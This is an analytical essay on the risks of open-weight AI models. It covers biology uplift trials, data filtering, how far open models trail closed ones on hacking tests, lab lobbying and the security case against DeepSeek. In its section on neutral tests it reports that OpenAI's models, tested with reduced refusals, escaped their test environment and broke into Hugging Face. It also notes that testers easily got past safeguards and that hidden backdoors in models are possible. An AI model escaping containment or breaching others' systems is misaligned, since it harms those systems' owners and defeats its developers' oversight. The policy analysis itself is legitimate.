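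The results still count against the strongest warnings of 2023. No open-weight model was then as capable as GPT-4, so if GPT-4's help was hard to detect, Llama 2's was probably smaller. The results also count against the idea that safety funding always led to alarming findings. RAND had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI, as a closed lab, might have gained from alarming findings.

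### From written tests to the laboratory

The models then improved quickly. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images, meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. By December 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were outperforming experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work.

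A high score shows that a model can give correct answers, but a beginner may not be able to use them. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether beginners could, with very different results.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those with only the internet. This is evidence that AI adds a great deal to web search on such tasks. But most participants also reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the closed models' safeguards, which suggests that opening the weights might have added less than people assume.

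The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a laboratory trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Half could use the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and half could use only the web. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

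Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More people with AI succeeded at keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

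So few people finished that the main comparison is weak evidence. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the web group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the pooled range is more useful, because it makes a very large benefit for a typical task unlikely, at least with those models and beginners.

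The trial also suggests why good test scores did not carry over to the lab. Models often gave wrong details in one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's comparison.

The trial ran with the AI companies' safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, switched off. This makes it more relevant to open weights, because an open-weight model of the same ability would have no such filters either. According to AISI's report, open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. If that is right, the trial gives a rough idea of what beginners could have done with the open-weight models of early 2026.

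The trial is the best answer yet to 1a3orn's complaint about experiments that could produce only one result. Its designers registered the main outcome in advance. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Meta as well as the leading closed labs. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design but did not control it. The study would have been a poor choice for a funder that wanted only a frightening result.

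Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that such trials test the wrong thing because safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, meaning skills people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. But their success also left less room for AI to help. Almost no one completed the harder tasks, with or without AI.

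No published trial has repeated this experiment with the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not describe the worst case even for the models available then, especially if attackers used specialised tools. Trained biologists might also benefit more than beginners, because they can tell when the model is wrong.

### Testing and filtering before release

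In 2025, OpenAI tested the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, the company trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "high" risk level. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

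This is a better test than asking whether the finished model refuses bad requests, because it allows for somebody removing the safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss soon appeared. They also point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

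Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own release against a baseline that keeps changing, which is a weakness of using marginal risk to make decisions. Each new model can pass because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one published. After ten such releases the total increase in risk may be large, although no single developer added much. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed standard, as OpenAI did with its "high" level, but the developer still chooses that standard.

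Another approach is to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Soice and colleagues suggested this in 2023, estimating that removing less than 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. 1a3orn, who disagreed with them about almost everything else, also saw promise in it. Gopal and colleagues had reported that extra training on virology papers did not make Llama 2 noticeably more useful. 1a3orn reasoned that if this held generally, developers could safely release models that had never learned the subject.

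O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration that included the open-source research group EleutherAI and AISI. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models did about as well as others on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the removed knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after much less training.

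Filtering has limits. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a larger model might infer some of the information removed from its training data. Even so, the result weakens the claim that any capable open-weight model must be dangerous in biology, and it gives open developers a practical safeguard. Critics could fairly object if a government proposed to ban open release without first considering filtering.

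### How far open weights trail in hacking

Researchers can measure hacking ability more directly than biological danger, because they can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

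AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times. Some were suitable for a technically minded novice and others for an expert with ten years of experience. The second was a set of simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

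Other measurements use different tests and models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used a cyber index built by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised that index in *The Epoch Brief* in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared general ability.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag behind closed models |
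|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

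These figures put the lag in hacking at well under a year, but they do not show whether it has changed since July. According to Aspen Digital, a joint British and American assessment placed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, above GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

A lag in capability does not measure marginal risk. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company. The lag does help with the framework's fifth step, which assesses how easily people can defend themselves. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The lag indicates roughly how long that advantage lasts, and AISI describes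 it as preparation time.

AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its testers, who easily got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals, and that open-weight models were cheaper to run. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

The closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will be able to do the same in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned in July that past lags do not show whether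 open models will repeat the latest jumps.

### Has the predicted harm arrived?

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people predicted what would happen if such a model became freely available. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of it, "it would be an actual disaster". GLM-5.3 has since provided an approximate test of these predictions.

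Nathan Lambert, who has long defended open models, wrote in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that there was little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He thought that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine. Within weeks, a run of critical software flaws emerged that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what would be an expensive change in how companies maintain software.

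October's events are hard to interpret. Defenders with closed models also find flaws, and it is a success for them when somebody reports and repairs one. An attack would be evidence against open weights only if it could be traced to an open-weight model and the attacker could not have done it without one. Lambert described no such case. Anthropic itself reported in 2025 that hackers had misused closed models as well.

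There is better evidence that an open-weight model could do harm. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test for Epoch AI, which found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws for which Firefox's developers had published fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Lambert replied that a working attack is only one stage of a crime and that several other things must go right for the attacker. That is true, but attackers used to need scarce expertise for this stage, and companies that take weeks to deliver a fix now have a reason to deliver it faster.

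Both sides' predictions were too simple. No disaster like the one Wiblin described has become public, which counts against the strongest warnings. But only a few months have passed, and victims often discover or disclose break-ins late. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. An open-weight model can now build working attacks, so their low estimate of the added risk needs to be redone.

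### What became of the early evidence

The 2023 biology studies have been neither confirmed nor refuted. Nobody has shown that Llama 2 made a biological attack more likely, and a co-author of the main paper accepted that it had not shown this. The accusers were therefore right about the evidence available when advocates first proposed rules that would have covered such models. The prediction about later models has more support, because AI now helps beginners substantially with biology on a computer. Nobody knows whether any model released in the past year helps them enough in a laboratory to make an attack more likely.

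Critics can no longer dismiss the danger of hacking with open-weight models as speculation, because these models have carried out much of the relevant work in newer tests. It is still uncertain how much releasing weights adds to the danger, since attackers can also misuse closed models. That depends partly on the closed labs' safeguards. Releasing a model of the same ability adds little if those safeguards are easy to evade, and more if they become hard to evade.

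An experiment could reduce this uncertainty by giving the same tasks to three groups: one with a current open-weight model, one with an equally capable closed model with its safeguards on, and one with only the web. The closed labs could help pay for it, but they would have to accept that the first two groups might do equally well.

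## What have closed labs asked governments to do about open weights?

The claim about lobbying is the easiest of the accusation's four claims to check, because companies put many of their requests in writing. No closed lab has publicly asked the American government for a general ban on open-weight models. OpenAI came closest. In 2023 it wanted the most capable models, open or closed, to require licences, and in 2025 it asked for a ban whose wording could cover Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic has mostly asked for compulsory testing, and Google has asked for less than either company.

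These requests would affect different developers, though critics often call them all lobbying against open source. A ban on publishing weights would stop every open developer. Licences or tests for all powerful models would affect only the few developers near the frontier, whether or not they publish their weights. A ban on Chinese models might help American open developers, because it would remove their strongest competitors. Closed labs have also asked governments to support open release, which does not fit the accusation unless those requests are insincere.

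### Licences for the most powerful models

Much of the suspicion goes back to Sam Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the safety rules. He suggested that the threshold cover models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents, but said that the amount of computation used in training would be easiest to measure. The proposal was aimed at future systems on the way to AGI, and he saw no need for a licensing agency for the models of the day. He also said that the rules should not slow down startups or open-source projects, although he thought these would still have to meet some requirements because small models can also do harm.

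Six days later Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They wanted an international authority, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to examine the most advanced AI projects, test them against safety standards and restrict how widely developers could deploy the resulting systems. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to work on systems below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They judged the risks of existing systems to be similar to those of other internet technologies.

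Under either plan, Meta could probably have kept publishing Llama, which was weaker than GPT-4. An open developer that caught up would have needed permission and would have struggled to get it, because the international authority was also to set security requirements. An official who requires one company to protect its weights from theft is unlikely to let another post similar weights online. Open models would therefore have been exempt only while they stayed behind. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes keeping open models behind closed ones as an unspoken consensus among AI companies, and warns that it would leave everyone else renting capable AI from a handful of firms.

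The large companies did not agree on licensing. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also proposed licences that May, both for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. A data-centre licence suits a company that runs its own service, but people can run a downloaded model wherever they have the hardware. But in June Google told the NTIA that it would rather have existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields, with advice from a central technical agency, than create a "Department of AI".

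Anthropic's position was closer to OpenAI's. Dario Amodei told senators in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders. He did not object to small open models, but said that larger ones were heading down a very dangerous path because their developers could not control them after release. Although he did not ask for a ban, his testimony is better evidence for the accusation than anything Yann LeCun cited that October, because Amodei named open release itself as a danger and two of the senators listening proposed licensing two months later.

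In Europe, OpenAI had asked for lighter rules. According to documents that TIME published in June 2023, the company lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, which carried heavy obligations. OpenAI seems to have wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for the products it already sold. This lobbying was self-interested, but it did not burden open developers, who would have benefited from the same exemption.

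### The 2024 consultation on open weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights. NTIA opened the consultation the following February and received more than 300 comments (NTIA, 2024), or 362 according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. NTIA asked about risks, benefits and appropriate policies, so any closed lab that wanted restrictions on open weights had a clear opportunity to ask for them.

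OpenAI (2024) wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open-weight models and ones that companies offer through their own services. It said that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more, open-weight or not, should assess whether these could cause a catastrophe and, if the risk was high, reduce it before release. It argued that developers of cheaper models should not have to make such assessments, because the expense could take up much of a small budget and discourage competition. OpenAI no longer asked for the licensing agency it had requested the year before, and it praised the voluntary approach of the government's new AI Safety Institute.

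An open developer above that line would still have a harder task than a closed one, because it cannot rely on filters or ban users. OpenAI gave the example of government-backed hackers that it and Microsoft had caught using its models. It could not have stopped them if they had been running the weights themselves. OpenAI suggested that a dangerous open release might be made safer by preparing the rest of the world for it, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to the model, though no developer can do most of this alone.

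OpenAI admitted that this difference mattered little at the time, because it did not consider even its own best models especially risky. It also expected the most advanced capabilities of 2024 to become widespread eventually. The comment describes a real disadvantage for open developers, but that disadvantage comes from how published weights work, and OpenAI did not propose adding to it.

In an essay on outside testing the same month, Anthropic said it thought the vast majority of existing AI systems, and perhaps all of them, were safe to publish, but that openly releasing the most advanced systems might eventually become hard to reconcile with public safety. Google and Microsoft did not ask for a ban either, and by then both were publishing small open-weight models, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi.

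In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act on them. Open-source advocates welcomed this as a victory, though the closed labs had publicly taken much the same position that spring.

### California's SB 1047

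SB 1047, a California bill, would have required safety testing for many of the most expensive models. It would also have required what the Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024) called "effectively a kill switch", which alarmed open-source developers. If the closed labs had wanted regulation to suppress open competitors, they should have welcomed the bill.

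OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in an August 2024 letter that the federal government should handle the risks of advanced AI and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google also raised concerns, which put both companies on the same side as Meta and many open-source developers. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and then opposed it once it was proposed. Open-source advocates doubted OpenAI's sincerity too, but because they suspected it of wanting regulation that would suppress open models.

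Anthropic at first withheld its support for the bill and asked for amendments. It mainly wanted the state to prescribe fewer precautions in advance and to punish companies whose carelessness led to a disaster. After lawmakers made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". He said he was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). The amendments Anthropic sought lightened the bill for every developer it covered, open or closed. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

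### Chinese models in the 2025 submissions

By the next spring, the top AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to projecting confidence about growth and about beating China, as the reporter observed in Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. That March, in its submission to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It recommended that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese-made equipment, as well as Chinese-made models that violate users' privacy and create security risks such as the theft of intellectual property.

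OpenAI did not frame this as a request about open weights, but the most discussed Chinese model at the time was DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download. The privacy complaint fits DeepSeek's app, which sends conversations to servers in China, much better than it fits a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that it did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek. It said it wanted more countries to have access to American computing power, on condition that their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology. Even on this narrower reading, a foreign company that served DeepSeek's weights from such a data centre might have had to stop.

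This is the strongest support for the accusation in any closed lab's submission, because the ban could have removed a free competitor that had just embarrassed OpenAI. But it would not have affected American and European open developers, so it is clearer evidence of hostility to a rival than of hostility to openness.

In the same submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation on testing. Two years earlier, Altman had wanted compulsory licences. Over those two years the government had become much less interested in regulation, while the evidence about the danger had not become more reassuring, so politics explains the change better than safety concerns do.

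Anthropic asked the White House to build up the government's ability to test models for national-security risks and to tighten export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when testers made their malicious intent obvious, but it did not ask for a ban on R1. Google mainly wanted lighter copyright and export rules. It also argued that a model's original developer often cannot see or control what other companies do with it and that responsibility should reflect this, a principle from which open developers have more to gain than Google does.

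AI Frontiers wrote later in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for licensing and for export controls on frontier models. OpenAI had asked for licensing, but Anthropic's public requests about exports were mostly about chips. Anthropic largely supported a January 2025 rule that restricted exports of model weights but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

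### What lobbying disclosures leave out

American law requires companies to report quarterly how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which subjects and bills they discussed. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. The bills OpenAI named in 2024 included the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both would have given the government's AI testing body a permanent basis in law, and neither would have restricted open weights.

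A company does not have to report which side it took on a bill, what changes it wanted or how much it spent lobbying on that bill. If a closed lab's lobbying report lists a bill that would hurt open developers, that proves the lab lobbied on the bill, but not whether it wanted to pass, defeat or amend it.

Federal reports also omit lobbying in the states, where OpenAI has put much of its effort. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Lehane calls the plan "reverse federalism", which means getting enough states to pass similar safety laws that Congress eventually adopts them nationwide. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers to object to a bill's AI provisions and recommend something closer to an Illinois bill, while Anthropic supported the Massachusetts version. Those letters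 show what each company wanted, which a disclosure form would not have shown.

In 2026 Anthropic gave a draft federal bill to a small number of congressional offices. The draft became public only when Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want now

By then, OpenAI was again proposing compulsory rules. Its June plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

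Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress in September to legislate before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, and wrote that safety policy should not "become open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed and are not at the frontier. But he also expected open models to keep getting closer to the frontier, and a developer whose open model reaches it would presumably have to follow the same rules as OpenAI.

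A framework that Anthropic also published in June (Anthropic, 2026) would impose duties on developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting this test. A university or small startup could publish weights without any duties under the framework, however capable its model.

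Anthropic went further than OpenAI on enforcement. The strictest of the options it offered lawmakers would let an agency fine a developer, block new model releases until the developer corrected a violation, and, in extreme cases, order it to restrict access to models already in use.

The leaked draft was much weaker. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death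 or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic's AI bill angered safety advocates. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price.

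Most of these faults would help an open developer. Cheap audits help companies with little money, and a developer fighting a blocking order could tell the court about everyone waiting to build on its model. The government would also struggle to prove imminent harm before anyone had downloaded the weights, and after that an order would come too late. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, which can work for a closed model because its owner can switch it off.

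The draft would therefore do almost nothing to suppress open weights. It also fell short of what Anthropic had said in public. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California safety law, it said that regulators should be able to update their rules as the technology changed. By Hashim's account, the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought that Anthropic was putting its business interests first. Hashim thought it was doing so because a capricious administration had targeted the company, which now wanted protection from it. Cimino has promised to revise the part that would override state laws and said Anthropic was open to discussing the rest.

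Outsiders have twice obtained a closed lab's private requests to governments, OpenAI's in Europe and Anthropic's in Washington. Both times, the lab wanted lighter rules than its public warnings would suggest. Two cases are not many, but if the labs were secretly pressing for rules to drive out open developers, these requests should have shown some sign of it.

OpenAI and Google both signed a July 2026 letter supporting open release. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) published on its website, accepts that modified weights are hard to trace but rejects prohibition as a solution. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

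### Could an open release pass a neutral test?

The more careful accusers object mainly to rules that treat all models alike on paper but that only a closed lab can satisfy, and less to bans. AI Frontiers argues that closed developers can comply more easily with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability because they control who uses their models. Stanciuc (2026) remarked in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. How far this objection applies to the 2026 plans depends on the specific duty.

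Running tests and publishing the results is no harder for an open developer than for a closed one of the same size. OpenAI did both before it released gpt-oss. Even AI Frontiers, which wants open models at the frontier, accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before release and a written account of the decision, and sees few good objections to this. Cost is a difficulty for small teams. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a wealthy lab can absorb it more easily, but that the right solution is to exempt smaller developers, as long as AI labs do not set the thresholds alone.

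Developers of models that rival the best closed ones will often be too big for the exemption, because those models cost so much to train. Anthropic's spending threshold would bring such a company under the rules even if it had no revenue.

The tests can be harder for an open model to pass than for a closed one. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into computers, and both would be dangerous without safeguards. One company keeps its model behind filters and account checks, and the other publishes the weights. Under Anthropic's framework, officials could act if a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", even after accounting for active safeguards. The company that kept its model closed might well satisfy the officials, but the one that published the weights would not.

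OpenAI wants a similar standard for the government's own purchases. Federal agencies could use only frontier systems that had gone through a recognised evaluation, and evaluators would judge the whole system, including its safeguards, rather than the model alone. This would make it easier for open-weight models to qualify, because another company could add its own filters to one and submit the combined system for evaluation.

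A test that the closed model passes and the open one fails can be fair, because the closed model really is safer if its filters work. The rule improperly favours closed labs only if evaluators give credit for safeguards that attackers can get around, so a fair test would include skilled people trying to get around them. It would also have to cover how the lab uses its models internally. Mishcon de Reya recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had been testing the models with some of their refusals reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment. An evaluation of the version that customers use would have missed this. Both labs' plans provide for some scrutiny of internal use.

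Duties that continue after release are the hardest for an open developer to meet, because it cannot recall its weights if ordered to restrict access. If officials found a published model too dangerous, Anthropic's framework would also let them bar the developer from releasing anything else until it had fixed the problem. An open developer might be unable to do that, while a closed lab could tighten its filters and resume releasing models within days.

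Other obstacles look accidental. Anthropic wants developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, and its list includes the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification of a covered model's weights". At a closed lab, that would mean someone had broken in. But outsiders often strip the safeguards from open-weight models, as they did with gpt-oss, and whether this is authorised depends on the licence. Anthropic was probably thinking of companies like itself. OpenAI avoided a similar problem by asking companies to protect their "unreleased" weights, which leaves them free to publish.

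OpenAI's plan calls for thresholds to determine when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation, but leaves open whether other people's modifications would count as later versions. No company could submit every modification of a popular open model for testing. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that developers had shared 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

Lawmakers could fix most of these defects without reducing safety, for example by limiting the incident rule to weights that developers keep private, but the problem of passing the test would remain. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, a compulsory test that can block its release amounts to a ban on publishing its weights, even if the law doesn't mention weights. Anthropic's June framework would allow such a ban for the largest developers. OpenAI's would not, because under it CAISI could only advise.

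## Is the national-security case against Chinese open-weight models sound?

Parts of the case are sound. Typing secrets into a Chinese company's app is a real risk, and nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour in a model whose maker answers to a rival government. But the first risk largely disappears when people run the weights on their own computers, and the complaint that Chinese models have weak safeguards applies to American open-weight models as well. The accusation that Chinese labs copied American models concerns how those labs trained their own models, not whether the models endanger their users. American officials often treated these arguments as one, which gave critics reason to suspect that they were protecting American companies.

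### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and its licence allowed commercial use. DeepSeek also offered it through a free app, which soon topped Apple's American download chart. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because investors wondered whether AI would need as many of Nvidia's chips as they had assumed.

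Before DeepSeek released R1, people who wanted to restrict open weights mostly argued with Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg could tell senators that open release would keep the technical standard American. After R1, the best-known open-weight model was Chinese. People who distrusted open release could now present restrictions as a way to resist China, and a closed lab could describe a free competitor as a foreign threat, as OpenAI did in its March 2025 submission to the Trump administration.

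R1 also raised doubts about the American policy of denying China advanced chips. In GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?*, Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University said the policy meant Chinese developers needed to find more efficient methods.

Most of the security arguments depend on whether someone runs a downloaded copy or uses DeepSeek's own service.

| Concern | Downloaded weights | DeepSeek's app or API |
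|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | No, unless connected software sends it | Yes |
| Censorship and bias | Yes, though users can retrain the model | Yes |
| Hidden flaws or backdoors | Possible | Possible, and the company can change the model at any time |
| Weak safeguards | Yes, as with other open weights | Yes, though the company could add filters |
| Dependence on a rival | For future versions | For continued access too |
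| Copying by distillation | Concerns how the lab trained the model | The same |

### Where the data goes

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, April 2025) reported that DeepSeek's app sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated a Chinese military company. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services, so an official who pastes a confidential document into the app has to assume that the Chinese state could read it.

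This doesn't apply to a copy on the user's own computer. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* distinguishes DeepSeek's own service from a local copy and from a copy hosted by another company, where privacy depends on the host. He suggests running the weights with a network monitor open to confirm that nothing leaves the machine. Hartford has an interest here because he makes uncensored open models. But a former State Department official who wants restrictions on Chinese models also accepts, in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, that a model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China.

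Companies increasingly use models as agents, which can open files, send emails and run programs. Even if the agent runs locally, an attacker who tricks it can make it leak data, although the data would go to the attacker and not necessarily to China.

### The government's tests

Most of the public evidence comes from CAISI, the government's testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The former official recalled in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat inside the government for months.

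CAISI published a broader evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* uses 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

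Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But being slow or expensive makes a model a bad purchase without making it a threat to the country. A less capable model is also less useful to criminals, so the performance results weaken the argument about misuse.

Hartford called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a "political hit piece". He objected that outsiders could not repeat some of the tests because they were private, that CAISI had not checked American models for American bias, and that it had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. The last objection is wrong, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Keeping tests private also helps prevent developers from training on the questions, deliberately or not. CAISI described the results more carefully than Lutnick did. MeriTalk reported that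 CAISI called them preliminary and acknowledged limitations in its measurements.

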